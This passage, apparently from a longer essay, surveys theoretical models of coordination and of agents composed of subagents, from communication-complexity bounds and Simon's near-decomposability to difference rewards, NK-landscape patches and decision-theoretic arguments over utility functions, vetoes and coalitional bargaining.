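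This bound holds even if both depots are honest. Exponential communication can be necessary even to do better than giving the whole fleet to whichever depot values it more. But this is a worst-case result that lets the depots value combinations of vehicles in any way. If each vehicle had a fixed value regardless of the others, the depots could just send 40 numbers. If the vehicles were identical, Nisan and Segal showed that a very good division would need exponentially less communication than a perfect one. The theorem therefore limits how efficiently parties can share complicated resources, and the number of vehicles matters more than the number of depots. A single controller that already held both depots' valuations would not have to send them, but it would still have to store and search them.

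Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks what it costs for *N* agents to reach similar estimates on *M* tasks. The agents may be people or AI systems, and each starts with its own beliefs. They have agreed when, with high probability, every pair's estimates for every task differ by no more than ε. Nayebi proves that in some cases any method needs a number of bits proportional to at least

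M × N² × log(1/ε)

Doubling the number of tasks therefore doubles the communication needed, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. This is a worst-case bound, but it applies even to perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power.

The squared term needs some caution. An earlier full version, Nayebi (2025), derives it by adding up the communication required for each pair of agents, with a sum as the example task. But the pairs don't have to communicate separately. If a thousand agents each hold one number and want to know the total to within one part in a thousand, they can send their numbers to a hub that adds them up and returns the total. This takes tens of thousands of bits, while a separate exchange of ten bits for every pair would take about five million. A hub might not help with some other tasks.

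Nayebi also gives an example in which two computationally limited agents work on one task with very loose standards of agreement. They might need so many steps that the number has more than ten trillion digits. That is an upper limit on the time one particular procedure takes, so it doesn't show that every procedure is that slow.

Agents need less communication to agree when they start with similar beliefs. For one broad class of procedures, Nayebi proves a stronger bound on the communication required, which also grows with the number of possible states of the world multiplied by the distance between the agents' initial beliefs. This additional term disappears when the agents start with the same beliefs. The bound assumes that the agents must agree about everything, but a delivery firm's Leeds and Bristol depots can act as one agent without agreeing about traffic in Bristol, as long as they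 agree on the matters where their decisions affect each other. Like the other results on communication, the bound implies that larger groups need more communication but doesn't specify a size at which they stop working.

Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, finds that a difference in capacity between agents sets a minimum on how much they must communicate. In one example, an agent with sixteen memory states can distinguish 781 kinds of history, while an agent with one memory state can distinguish only 289. The larger agent may know that two histories call for different actions when the smaller one can't tell them apart. If all the kinds of history are equally common, the larger agent has to send at least log₂(781/289), or about 1.4, bits per step to get its intentions across. For agents of equal capacity this minimum is zero, but Nixon assumes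 that the agents have seen the same history. Equal agents that have seen different things, such as two identical dispatchers in different cities, would still have to tell each other about the roads.

### Thermodynamic Coordination Theory

The most sweeping claim of a ceiling comes from the physicist Atma Anand. Anand (2025), in *Coordination Requires Simplification*, argues that the information needed for coordination grows with the square of the number of agents and the square of the number of objectives. The proposed minimum is

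N·K·log K·(1 − ρ) + [N(N − 1)/2] × [d(d + 3)/2] × log(1/ε)

where *N* is the number of agents, *K* the size of each agent's internal model in bits, ρ the overlap between their models, *d* the number of objectives and ε the precision required. The first term covers learning about one another's models, and the second covers settling every objective between every pair.

Anand illustrates this with a restaurant bill. Four diners who want to pay for what they ate and also be fair must exchange about 110 bits. Eight diners who also consider diets and incomes must exchange about 1,210 bits, while a person's working memory holds roughly 100 bits, so they give up and split the bill equally. Anand thinks large organisations and AI systems simplify their goals for the same reason, and that no new method of coordinating can avoid this much communication without losing accuracy.

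The squared term depends on the assumption that every pair has to negotiate separately. The eight diners could instead tell one person what they ate and what they can afford, and let that person do the arithmetic. By Anand's figures, their individual information comes to 320 bits, and most of the 840 bits of negotiation between pairs would be unnecessary.

Anand also calculates that the number of pairs grows much more slowly when agents form groups. The million drivers in the first example make up about 500 billion pairs. If they form 10,000 groups of 100, with drivers dealing individually only with others in their group and the groups dealing with one another as units, about 100 million pairs remain. Adding levels until each unit deals with only nine others at its own level reduces the total to about five million. In Anand's formula for such hierarchies, the total grows in direct proportion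 to the number of agents, so the number of pairs per agent stays the same.

Anand replies that each level loses information, so a hierarchy gives up complete coordination. That is a fair point about drivers in different groups whose conflicts never reach the right level. But how much detail a summary loses depends on how strongly the groups interact, and Anand's argument doesn't show that the work of coordination must grow with the square of the number of agents.

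Anand also claims that even agents with nearly identical models must exchange everything once to discover how much they have in common. This seems wrong for agents that already know they are alike. For example, two depots that know they have the same printed timetable don't need to read it to each other.

Other parts of the theory are less developed. Anand proposes a "coordination temperature", which measures how much the agents' models differ, and a critical value above which accurate coordination breaks down. Anand suggests a formula for that value by analogy with physics and leaves a rigorous derivation to later work.

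The theory is also hard to test. One possible counterexample is Wikipedia, where about 40,000 active editors maintain some seven million articles. Anand counts it as support, because the editors put in constant effort and still have a backlog. But Anand cites an average of 5.8 hours a week per editor, which would leave an editor who dealt with every other editor about half a second a week for each. The editors evidently coordinate in some other way, mostly by working on different articles.

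Anand's remaining argument draws on Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no voting method can combine people's rankings while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem allows voters' rankings to differ in any way. It is an obstacle for a group whose members want different things, but the parts of a unitary agent all serve one objective and so share one ranking.

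## Models of dividing one objective among parts

Even if every part of an agent ranks outcomes the same way, few parts can use that ranking directly. For example, a firm's driver can't judge each turn by its effect on the firm's profit, so the driver needs an assigned objective instead. Only some ways of dividing an objective exactly serve the objective of the whole.

### Stable parts and weak links

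*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) uses a parable about two watchmakers to explain why complex systems so often consist of parts. Hora and Tempus both make watches with 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. When he answers a call, he loses only the unit he is working on.

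Suppose each man has a one in a hundred chance of being interrupted by a call whenever he adds a part. Tempus then finishes about 44 of every million watches he starts, while Hora finishes nine out of ten units he starts. Simon calculated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. This is roughly double the correct figure, because Simon counted the five or so parts that Hora loses in an interrupted unit but not the ten he places in a finished one. With both included, Tempus places about 2.3 million parts per finished watch and Hora about 1,170, so the ratio is nearer 2,000.

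Hora's advantage depends on frequent interruptions. If the chance of a call were one in 10,000, Tempus would need about 1,050 placements and Hora about 1,110, because Hora also has to join his units together. The parable therefore gives a reason to expect stable parts in systems that grow under frequent disturbance, including living things, but not to expect those parts to have goals. Simon did mention one case where the parts had goals, the empire of Alexander the Great, which broke up after his death into some of the political systems that had composed it. But those systems had their own interests before Alexander joined them together.

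Simon's example of a safe comes closer to dividing an objective. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, and a burglar with no clues would need about fifty billion billion tries on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 tries are enough. Ten burglars could then take one dial each, and each would serve the group perfectly by caring only about their own dial's click. The division works because the right setting for one dial doesn't depend on the others, and because each burglar can hear when a dial is right.

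Most parts of real systems affect one another at least a little, and Simon's idea of near-decomposability covers many of these cases. He imagined a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided by thin partitions into cubicles that all start at different temperatures. Over a few hours, the rooms barely affect one another, and the cubicles within each room reach nearly the same temperature while the rooms still differ. Over several days, the rooms also reach nearly the same temperature, and one thermometer per room is enough to predict how their temperatures will change. Simon acknowledged that very few conceivable systems have this structure, though he thought it common in nature and society.

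If the delivery firm is like this building, head office needs only a few figures from each depot, and they can be several days old. This reduces the problem of delay Van Zandt and Radner identified, because the decisions that need information from every depot can wait. But weak effects add up over time, so someone has to take them into account.

### Dividing an objective with a price

Suppose the firm's routing program and its forecasting program share 25 units of computing power. Routing produces a value of 3√x from *x* units, and forecasting produces 4√y from *y* units. A central planner who knew both formulas could calculate the best split, but a coordinator who knows neither can set a price per unit and tell each program to maximise its own value minus what it pays.

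At a price of 0.5 per unit, routing maximises 3√x − 0.5x. It does this by requesting 9 units, the point at which another unit adds only as much value as it costs: 3/(2√x) = 0.5. For forecasting, the condition is 4/(2√y) = 0.5, so it requests 16 units. The requests total 25.

No other split is better. For any split that uses all 25 units, the total value equals

(3√x − 0.5x) + (4√y − 0.5y) + 12.5

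The first bracket can't exceed 4.5 and the second can't exceed 8, because those are the highest net values the two programs can reach. The total therefore can't exceed 25, and the split of 9 and 16 reaches it. The programs thus arrive at the joint optimum even though each maximizes only its own net value.

The coordinator can find the price by trial and error. At a price of 1, the programs request only 6.25 units in total, so the coordinator lowers it. At 0.4, they request about 39, so the coordinator raises it. This method is called *Lagrangian dual decomposition*, and the search for the right price is the "dual" of the original problem. It is one way to set the internal prices that the commenter on the chef essay imagined. With a million programs, each round requires one announcement and a million replies, so the number of messages grows with the number of programs rather than the number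 of pairs of programs.

Each program's assigned objective depends on the price, which the coordinator has to keep up to date. If forecasting became twice as valuable and the price stayed at 0.5, the forecasting program would request 64 units, more than twice the number available. The method also relies on honest requests, but parts whose preferences truly conflict may have reason to misstate their needs.

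A price is certain to work only if returns diminish, meaning each extra unit is worth no more than the one before. It can fail when resources come in indivisible units. Suppose the programs share two machines. Routing has a job worth 10 that needs both, and forecasting has a job worth 6 that needs one. The best plan gives both machines to routing. But routing will buy them only if they cost no more than 5 each, and forecasting will buy one unless the price is at least 6, so no price produces the best plan. At a price of 4, the programs request three machines. At 5.50, forecasting takes one and the other stands idle, so the firm gets 6 instead of 10.

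The coordinator could solve this by pricing combinations, such as 9 for the pair and 7 for a single machine. But twenty different machines form more than a million combinations, which leads back to the exponential communication in Nisan and Segal's theorem. The problem is milder where many small jobs compete for identical machines. If the coordinator accepts jobs in order of value per machine, starting with the highest, until the next one doesn't fit, the plan falls short of the best possible by less than the value of that job. This loss can be a large share of the total value with two machines but is tiny with ten thousand, so at least in this case, a larger system divides its objective more accurately.

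### Paying each part for the difference it makes

A price is useful only to parts that can measure the value of their own work, but often a part can observe only how well the whole is doing. Around 2000 the computer scientists David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer studied what to reward parts for in such cases, using a problem about a crowded bar.

*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* describes a version of the bar problem in which 168 simulated agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar, and a night goes badly if too many of them come. The best arrangement sends six agents to each of six nights and the other 132 to the remaining night, so that only one night is overcrowded. The agents learn by trial and error from rewards chosen by the designer.

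One natural reward divides each night's value equally among the agents who came. These shares add up exactly to the group's score, but they produced the worst results. The agents spread evenly over the week, about 24 a night, so every night was too crowded, and the group scored 3.25 on average. An agent that moved to a night already ruined by crowding would have helped the others but reduced its own share. Dividing an objective into targets that add up to the total therefore doesn't ensure that they are good targets.

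Another option is to give every agent the score of the whole group. No agent can then gain by harming the group, but each agent's score depends mostly on what the other 167 did. The average score was 6.01. In one set of runs, agents with this reward found the best arrangement, but it took them 6,500 simulated weeks.

Wolpert and Tumer's solution, the *difference reward*, gives each agent the global score minus the score the group would have had without that agent. With this reward, the agents found the best arrangement and averaged 13.05.

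For example, suppose a depot delivers 1,000 parcels on a day when a certain driver works the ring road, and would have delivered 960 without her. Her reward is 40. If she moves to the city centre and the depot's total rises to 1,010, her reward rises to 50. The 960 doesn't depend on where she drives, so any change she makes alters her reward and the depot's total by the same amount. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* gives the general form as

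reward = G − D

where *G* is the global score and *D* is any quantity that the agent's own action can't affect. Every such reward points the agent in the right direction, and a good choice of *D* also removes most of the noise that other agents cause. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes the subtraction as leaving the "signal" of the agent's own effect.

Wolpert and Tumer called the version that removes the agent, or fixes its action at a default, the "Wonderful Life" utility. In their "Aristocrat" utility, *D* is the average score over all the actions the agent might have taken. Agents can learn even more easily from this version, but it requires calculating the average. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* recommends the Wonderful Life version partly because it avoids this step.

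Even the simpler version can take a lot of computation. The designer needs the actual score and one hypothetical score for each agent, or 169 scores for 168 agents. If scoring a firm of a million drivers takes a million steps, rewarding all of them takes about a trillion steps. Near-decomposability greatly reduces the computation. When one guest leaves the bar, only one night changes, so the designer can rescore that night and ignore the other six. The most computation is needed where every part affects every other part. A real firm also can't observe what would have happened if the driver had stayed at home, so it has to estimate the 960. If the estimate wrongly varies with her route, her reward becomes a proxy objective.

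Another weakness of difference rewards is that they measure the effect of only one agent's change at a time. Suppose two drivers would both be faster if they swapped districts, but if either moved alone, one district would have no driver. Moving first would lower either driver's reward, so neither moves. The group is stuck at a *local optimum*, an arrangement that no single change improves, though a combination of changes would.

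### Selfish patches

The strongest model in favour of a ceiling comes from *Divide to Coordinate* (Kauffman, Macready and Dickinson, 1994), which reported that a system in which each part optimises only its own performance can find better solutions than one that judges every change by its effect on the whole. If this held generally, there would be a reason to divide a large system even if communication between its parts were unlimited.

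They used the *NK model*, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed to study evolution. It has *N* elements, each in one of two states, and each element's performance depends on its own state and the states of *K* others. In the delivery firm, each of *N* drivers might choose between two routes, and each driver's delays would depend on their own choice and those of *K* other drivers. For each driver, the model assigns a random score between 0 and 1 to every combination of those *K* + 1 choices, with lower scores being better. The firm's score is the average over all the drivers, so a random arrangement scores about 0.5.

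When *K* is 0, each driver can pick the faster route, and the separate choices add up to the best plan. As *K* rises, the choices conflict and the number of local optima grows. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* describes what Kauffman called a "complexity catastrophe", in which the local optima become hardly better than random arrangements if *K* grows along with *N*. If *K* stays small, a system can grow without this happening.

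This result concerns the arrangements where a simple search gets stuck, so it does not set a ceiling on complexity. When *K* has its maximum value of *N* − 1, a typical local optimum in a very large system scores close to 0.5, where lower is better. The best arrangement still scores a little under 0.2, however large *N* becomes. Good arrangements still exist, but a search that makes one change at a time almost never reaches them.

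Campbell, Feeney and colleagues (2008), in *Exploring modularity and hierarchy in the NK-landscape*, repeated Kauffman's test of patches on a smaller scale. They arranged 14,400 elements in a 120 by 120 grid with opposite edges joined, made each element's cost depend on its *K* nearest neighbours, and divided the grid into square patches. At each step, the program picked an element at random and switched its state if this lowered the cost of the element's own patch, even if it raised the cost of a neighbouring patch by more. When a single patch covered the whole grid, the program judged every switch by its effect on the total cost, as each element would under difference rewards.

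These are the average costs that Campbell and colleagues found, where lower is better:

| K | Every element for itself | Best intermediate patches | One patch for the whole grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.409 | 0.286 | 0.285 |
| 8 | 0.456 | 0.301 | 0.302 |
| 12 | 0.472 | 0.307 (10 by 10) | 0.315 |
| 24 | 0.485 | 0.339 (20 by 20) | 0.344 |

Patches made no real difference when *K* was 4 or 8, and helped by less than 3 percent when it was 12 or 24. Patches that were too small did much worse than the single optimiser. With *K* at 24, patches of 5 by 5 ended at 0.410.

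Selfishness can help because a search that accepts only improvements to the whole stops at the first local optimum. A selfish patch sometimes makes a switch that harms the whole, which can move the system away from a poor local optimum. If the patches are very small, they disturb one another so often that the system doesn't settle on a good solution. Kauffman and colleagues reported that the best divisions often lie near the boundary between systems that settle down and systems that don't.

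Campbell and colleagues also studied ten grids of 16 elements, small enough to test every starting arrangement. Judging by the whole grid lowered the average cost by 0.191, while using four permanent patches lowered it by only 0.134. Starting with four patches and then merging them into one lowered it by 0.200, and merging them in two stages lowered it by 0.208. In these cases, division helped only when it was temporary. Campbell and colleagues cautioned that the differences across their experiments were small and not always statistically significant.

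Siggelkow and Levinthal reached a similar result with a simulated firm in *Temporarily Divide to Conquer* (2003). The firm's activities strongly affected one another, and it had to find a new strategy after its market changed. It did better in the long run when two divisions first searched separately and head office then took over all the decisions than under either permanent central control or permanent division. Searching separately lowered performance in the short run, so a firm that needed quick results might still prefer to decide everything centrally.

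A single decision-maker can also divide a problem temporarily. *Dealing with Complexity* (Baumann and Siggelkow, 2015) simulates a problem solver who starts by adjusting a few elements, looking only at how those elements perform, and then widens the search step by step until it covers the whole system. On complex problems, this produced better final results than considering everything from the start. The paper's example is Team New Zealand, which designed a yacht for the America's Cup by working first on the hull, with only simple variations of the keel, while ignoring the mast and sails.

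The method worked best when the problem solver began with the elements that influence many others and later added those that depend on many others. It also took longer, and could lose its advantage under time pressure. But the benefit came from temporarily narrowing attention, which a unitary agent can do without giving any part its own goal. Such an agent could also escape a local optimum by trying two switches at once, starting again somewhere else, or occasionally accepting a change for the worse.

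The patches therefore reveal a weakness in one kind of local search, not a limit on agents. The comparisons in the table show that the benefit of patches depends on how many neighbours affect each element. They don't show whether unified search gets worse with size, because Campbell and colleagues used the same grid of 14,400 elements for every comparison.

Dividing an NK problem among selfish parts doesn't remove its difficulty, though NK problems can be hard for other methods too. If the elements form a line and each depends on those next to it, a computer can find the best arrangement in time that grows polynomially with *N* but exponentially with *K*. *The surprising little effectiveness of cooperative algorithms in parallel problem solving* (2019) explains that if each element depends on elements picked at random, the problem is NP-complete once *K* reaches 2, which means no known method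 solves it in polynomial time.

Even reaching a local optimum can take an extremely long time. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) proves that in some NK problems, every path of single improvements from certain starting points is exponentially long. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no search process can quickly reach a local optimum in all NK problems with *K* equal to 2, whether it uses a thousand selfish patches or one central optimiser.

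Permanent division can also prevent an institution from finding good solutions. In *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving*, Marengo and Dosi modelled institutions that look for solutions by trial and error. They found that a decentralised institution is very unlikely ever to reach the best solution when the elements of a problem depend heavily on one another. Its parts may never try the combinations of changes that the solution requires.

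A selfish patch seems to fit the definition of an independent objective, since it keeps improving its own result while the whole system does worse. But the program in these simulations can merge the patches without resistance, so their objectives are still assigned. A delivery firm that let Leeds and Bristol search separately for a year would gain only if both managers gave up their own targets when head office called them back. If the Leeds manager refused, the firm would be left with permanent patches, which did worse than a single optimiser on the small grids.

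## Decision-theoretic arguments about agents made of subagents

A Leeds manager who refuses to give up the depot's target has a goal that competes with the firm's. Some writers on AI expect capable agents to resolve such conflicts, because an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources without gaining anything in return. Others think a capable agent could keep different goals indefinitely. Both sides mostly start with subagents that already have different goals, so they discuss what happens to a conflict but seldom how it arises.

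### The case for a single utility function

Suppose a firm prefers a blue van to a green one, a red van to a blue one, and a green van to a red one, and will pay £10 for any swap it prefers. If it starts with a green van, a dealer can swap that for the blue one, then the red one, then the green one again. The firm ends up with its original van and £30 less. Philosophers call this a *money pump*, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) uses it to explain why we might expect agents to have consistent preferences.

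A *utility function* gives every outcome a number, and an agent maximises expected utility if it always picks the option with the highest average number, weighted by probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences fit this description if and only if they meet four conditions, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023):

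- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

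The argument about AI also includes the claims that an agent that breaks these conditions risks losses it could have avoided, and that sufficiently capable agents won't accept such losses. Thornley objects that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses. The link between breaking the conditions and risking losses comes from money pumps, which work only under further assumptions about how the agent chooses.

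A money pump can take money from an incoherent firm of one person as easily as from an incoherent firm of a million. The argument therefore gives agents of every size a reason to be coherent, meaning that they act on one utility function, but it doesn't show that they can be. *Math for AI safety* points out that the classical picture assumes unlimited computing power, since the agent has to update its beliefs exactly and search an exponentially large space of possible histories. A large firm can only approximate this, and the argument doesn't show whether the approximation gets worse as the firm grows.

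### Committees whose members can veto changes

A group can avoid cyclic preferences without having a utility function. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth imagines a committee of two that changes its pizza order only if neither member objects. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. The committee won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. No dealer can pump money out of it, because it never accepts a change that makes either member worse off.

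Wentworth argued that a committee like this can represent any preferences over a finite number of outcomes, as long as those preferences contain no cycles. Mathematicians call the number of members it needs the *order dimension* of the preferences. This number depends on how much the preferences conflict, not on how many people work for the agent, so the committee for a firm of a million people who all rank outcomes the same way needs only one member.

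Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that such a committee misses gains that its members could have had. In its example, John and David give each topping these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that half the time they have a mushroom pizza and someone offers them anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. John vetoes the anchovy and David vetoes the pepperoni, so they keep what they have. John's utility averages 1.5 and David's 2. If they promise beforehand not to use these vetoes, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, and the averages rise to 2 and 2.5. They get anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni replaces mushroom, which they both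 like less.

The promises need adjusting when the offers aren't equally common. If the pair starts with anchovy 80 percent of the time, giving up both vetoes would lower David's average from 2.6 to 2.2. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. When the two sign it, a lottery gives David's promise a one in four chance of binding him. They then eat anchovy 80 percent of the time, as before, and both averages rise by 0.2.

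Wentworth and Lorell conclude that members have an incentive to sign such contracts until the group acts on one utility function. They acknowledge that if John and David expect different offers, there may be no contract that attracts both, and bargaining over the terms can break down. They also acknowledge that their argument treats the pair as far-sighted when signing the contract but short-sighted when trading.

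Thornley thinks an agent can avoid these losses and still have incomplete preferences. For example, someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and adding or removing a dollar may not give them one. That person might swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. To prevent this, Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. This rule never requires the person to act against their preferences, because they don't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album.

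Thornley's answer to the pizza example is similar. If the pair can see that pepperoni will follow, they can accept the anchovy as a step towards it. Wentworth replied that real agents don't know which offers will come, and Thornley answered that they can plan with probabilities instead. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) presents theorems that support Thornley's side.

Whoever is right, the lack of a single utility function doesn't show that a group has stopped working as an agent, because a group can avoid obvious waste without one by planning its trades together. John and David's contract may make them look like one utility maximiser, but it doesn't make them a unitary agent, because David still prefers anchovy and would gain by using his veto after all.

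### Adding up the members' utilities

John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 about which utility function a group should have. Suppose that every member maximises expected utility, that the group does too, that they agree about probabilities, and that the group prefers one option to another whenever all its members do. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

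If two gambles give each member the same expected utility, every member is indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The group's ranking can therefore depend only on the members' expected utilities. A fifty-fifty mixture of two gambles must also be worth the average of the two, to each member and to the group, so the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The proof works for any number of members.

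Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, argued in March 2025 that maximizing a weighted sum of members' utilities is too inflexible. In his example, Alice and Bob each value cake in direct proportion to how much they get. If there are ten cakes and the group gives Alice's utility a weight of 0.6 and Bob's 0.4, then giving Alice *a* cakes yields a group utility of 0.6*a* + 0.4(10 − *a*), or 4 + 0.2*a*, which is highest when she gets all ten. If Bob's weight were even slightly higher than Alice's, he would get them all instead. With equal weights, the group is indifferent among all divisions, so a tiny bribe could determine which one it chooses.

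The members could toss a coin for the cakes, but a group that maximises expected utility can't prefer the toss to both of its possible results, because the toss is worth only the average of the two. Whoever loses also has a reason to back out. And the group can learn what its members want only by asking them, so members may gain by lying.

One commenter replied that Ngo hadn't taken Alice's preferences seriously enough. If she values cake in proportion to quantity, she should accept a fifty percent chance of slightly more than twice as many cakes. Suppose the pair has £10, and a cake will cost £1 for one of them and £2 for the other, but they don't yet know which. If they split the money evenly, each can expect 3.75 cakes. If they agree to give it all to whoever gets the cheaper cakes, each can expect five, so the second plan is better for both of them at the time they agree to it.

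The result is also less extreme if each extra cake is worth less than the one before. If Alice and Bob each value their cakes at the square root of the number they get, equal weights give them five each, and doubling Alice's weight gives her eight and Bob two.

Ngo accepted these points but thought that such agreements fail under slightly less ideal conditions. Alice and Bob have reason to misstate their costs, and whoever gets no cake has reason to break the deal. Outsiders can also exploit the deal, for example by offering the pair cheaper pies on condition that Alice eats them. Economists call a procedure *incentive-compatible* when each member does best by following it honestly, and a weighted sum of reported wishes doesn't have this property.

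These difficulties arise because Alice and Bob want different things. Two depots that care only about the firm's total profit have no reason to lie about what a van is worth to them and don't mind which of them gets it.

### Bargaining over procedures

Ngo's alternative is *coalitional agency*, in which subagents bargain over how the group will make decisions. They can't negotiate every outcome in advance because they can't foresee every situation, but they can agree on a procedure. In "I cut, you choose", for example, Alice divides a cake as evenly as she can because she expects Bob to take the larger piece. Other procedures give each subagent its own area of responsibility or let subagents vote between two options.

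For more complex agents, Ngo suggests using separate procedures for beliefs, plans and values. Subagents would bet on future events in an internal prediction market, and those that predicted well would gain influence. Subagents would also bid for the right to carry out a plan and keep whatever reward it earned, which would discourage them from exaggerating its value. To settle values, they would each vote for their favourite option, and each option's chance of winning would equal its share of the votes.

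This kind of vote encourages compromise. Suppose two members have equal shares and each values its own favourite at 1 and the other's at 0. If each votes for its own favourite, each can expect 0.5. If there is a compromise that both value at 0.8, they gain by both voting for it. But Ngo notes that members also have an incentive to start from extreme positions to win larger concessions.

One critic argued that a coalition like this is unstable, because its members might pick a leader at random and the group would then maximise the leader's utility. Ngo replied that choosing a leader at random is very inefficient. In the example above, it would give each member an expected utility of 0.5 instead of 0.8. He granted that countries do become dictatorships, but thought that they tend to lose out to countries that don't. Another commenter doubted this, because democracies have been dominant only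 since about the eighteenth century and AI may remove their advantage.

Ngo's reply deals with a random leader but not with Harsanyi's weighted sum. With equal weights, the compromise scores 1.6 and either favourite scores 1, so a utility maximiser would choose the compromise too. Another commenter argued more generally that if members won't accept a plan when another would be better for all of them, the group will end up maximising some weighted sum of their utilities, perhaps after tossing a coin to choose the weights.

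For example, suppose the depots in Leeds and Bristol both need the only spare van on Monday and Tuesday. The van is worth 10 to Leeds and 4 to Bristol on Monday, and 3 to Leeds and 9 to Bristol on Tuesday. If they toss a coin each day, each depot expects a total of 6.5. If they maximise the equally weighted sum, Leeds takes the van on Monday and gets 10, and Bristol takes it on Tuesday and gets 9. A procedure that seems fair for each decision can therefore be worse for everyone over many decisions. The case for coalitional agency is stronger when members can't trust one another's figures.

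Either arrangement needs members to keep their promises. In an earlier post, *Coalitional agency*, Ngo asks what would make agreements between subagents binding when nobody outside enforces them. An agent's later self may be much better informed and face strong pressure to abandon what its earlier self agreed to. Ngo speculates that the later self might still keep the agreement, because if it breaks its past self's commitments, it can expect its future self to break the ones it makes now. He leaves this for future research to establish.

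Ngo's critic also denied that agents need competing parts. An ordinary chess program searches through moves and scores the positions by a fixed rule, without any subagents. Ngo answered that a planner good enough to account for everything may not need a coalition, but any weaker one benefits from parts that think differently. A part that can't find the flaw in a clever plan may still recognise that such plans usually fail. This is a good reason to consult several models of the world, but those models could all serve the same objective.

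### Subagents as probability distributions

Jan Kulveit thinks this debate lacks a suitable mathematical language. In *Hierarchical Agency*, he compares its current state to the time before game theory, when knowledge about conflict and cooperation was scattered among military strategists, gamblers and moral philosophers. He wants a theory that describes wholes and parts with the same kind of mathematical object, represents their goals, and can express situations such as a whole gaining power at its parts' expense.

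A commenter on Kulveit's post gave a small example of why goals at one level may not carry over to the next. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. If both toss coins, we can explain each player's choice as an attempt to stop the other from predicting it. But we can't explain the pair's behaviour by a shared goal. The joint toss is worth the average of the four possible results, so no utility function makes it better than every fixed choice.

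In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) offer a theory that meets at least Kulveit's first requirement. They represent every agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and treat the outcomes it gives high probability as the ones it favours. An agent's welfare is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the outcome that occurs. They chose this measure because developers train language models to maximise the same quantity.

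Subagents combine by *logarithmic pooling*. For each outcome, we raise each subagent's probability to the power of that subagent's weight and multiply the results. We then rescale these products so that they sum to 1 across all outcomes. This gives another probability distribution, so the combined agent is the same kind of object as its subagents.

Lee and colleagues ask when every subagent is better off in the pool than acting alone. This is impossible with only two outcomes. If one subagent gives outcome A a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.6, the pool gives A a probability between the two. Both subagents favour A, so the one at 0.6 gains and the one at 0.8 loses.

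With three or more outcomes, every subagent can gain. For example, two subagents must choose a city for a warehouse, and both give Birmingham a probability of 90 percent. One gives Leeds 9 percent and Bristol 1 percent, and the other reverses these figures. With equal weights, the pool gives Birmingham 93.75 percent and the other cities 3.125 percent each. Each subagent's welfare rises from about −0.36 to −0.32. Simply averaging their probabilities would leave Birmingham at 90 percent and lower each subagent's welfare to about −0.45.

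Lee and colleagues prove that such groups can have any number of members. This counts against a fixed size limit in their model, but the proof shows only that suitable members exist for each size. They also prove that for every group size there are sets of subagents that no choice of weights can satisfy together, and that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses.

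Because of how the model measures welfare, either subagent in the warehouse example could raise its welfare to about −0.11 without a partner by choosing Birmingham every time, so some of the benefit of pooling comes from making the choice less random. The model also gives subagents fixed weights and leaves out lying, bargaining and broken promises, which were Ngo's main reasons for rejecting the weighted sum. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent in their model can be split into as many different subagents as one likes, so counting subagents doesn't measure an agent's size. They also caution that the components needn't correspond to anything identifiable inside a real AI model.

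### How the number of members matters

Vetoes block more proposals as a committee grows, if its members want different things. Suppose each member independently objects to half of all proposals. A committee of two accepts one proposal in four, a committee of ten accepts about one in a thousand, and a committee of thirty accepts about one in a billion. Contracts like John and David's could remove the deadlock, but thirty people would have to negotiate them. If the members shared one objective, they would all object to the same proposals, and a committee of any size would accept half of all proposals.

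Consulting every subagent can also take too much work. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo cites the economist Robin Hanson's idea that organisations rot as their parts become entangled, and concedes that a coalition risks this by letting many subagents weigh in on each decision. If a thousand subagents each raise one question a day and all comment on every question, they produce a million comments a day. Ngo suggests giving subagents clear areas of responsibility or reorganising them from time to time, though the subagents may not trust a reorganisation that comes from the top.

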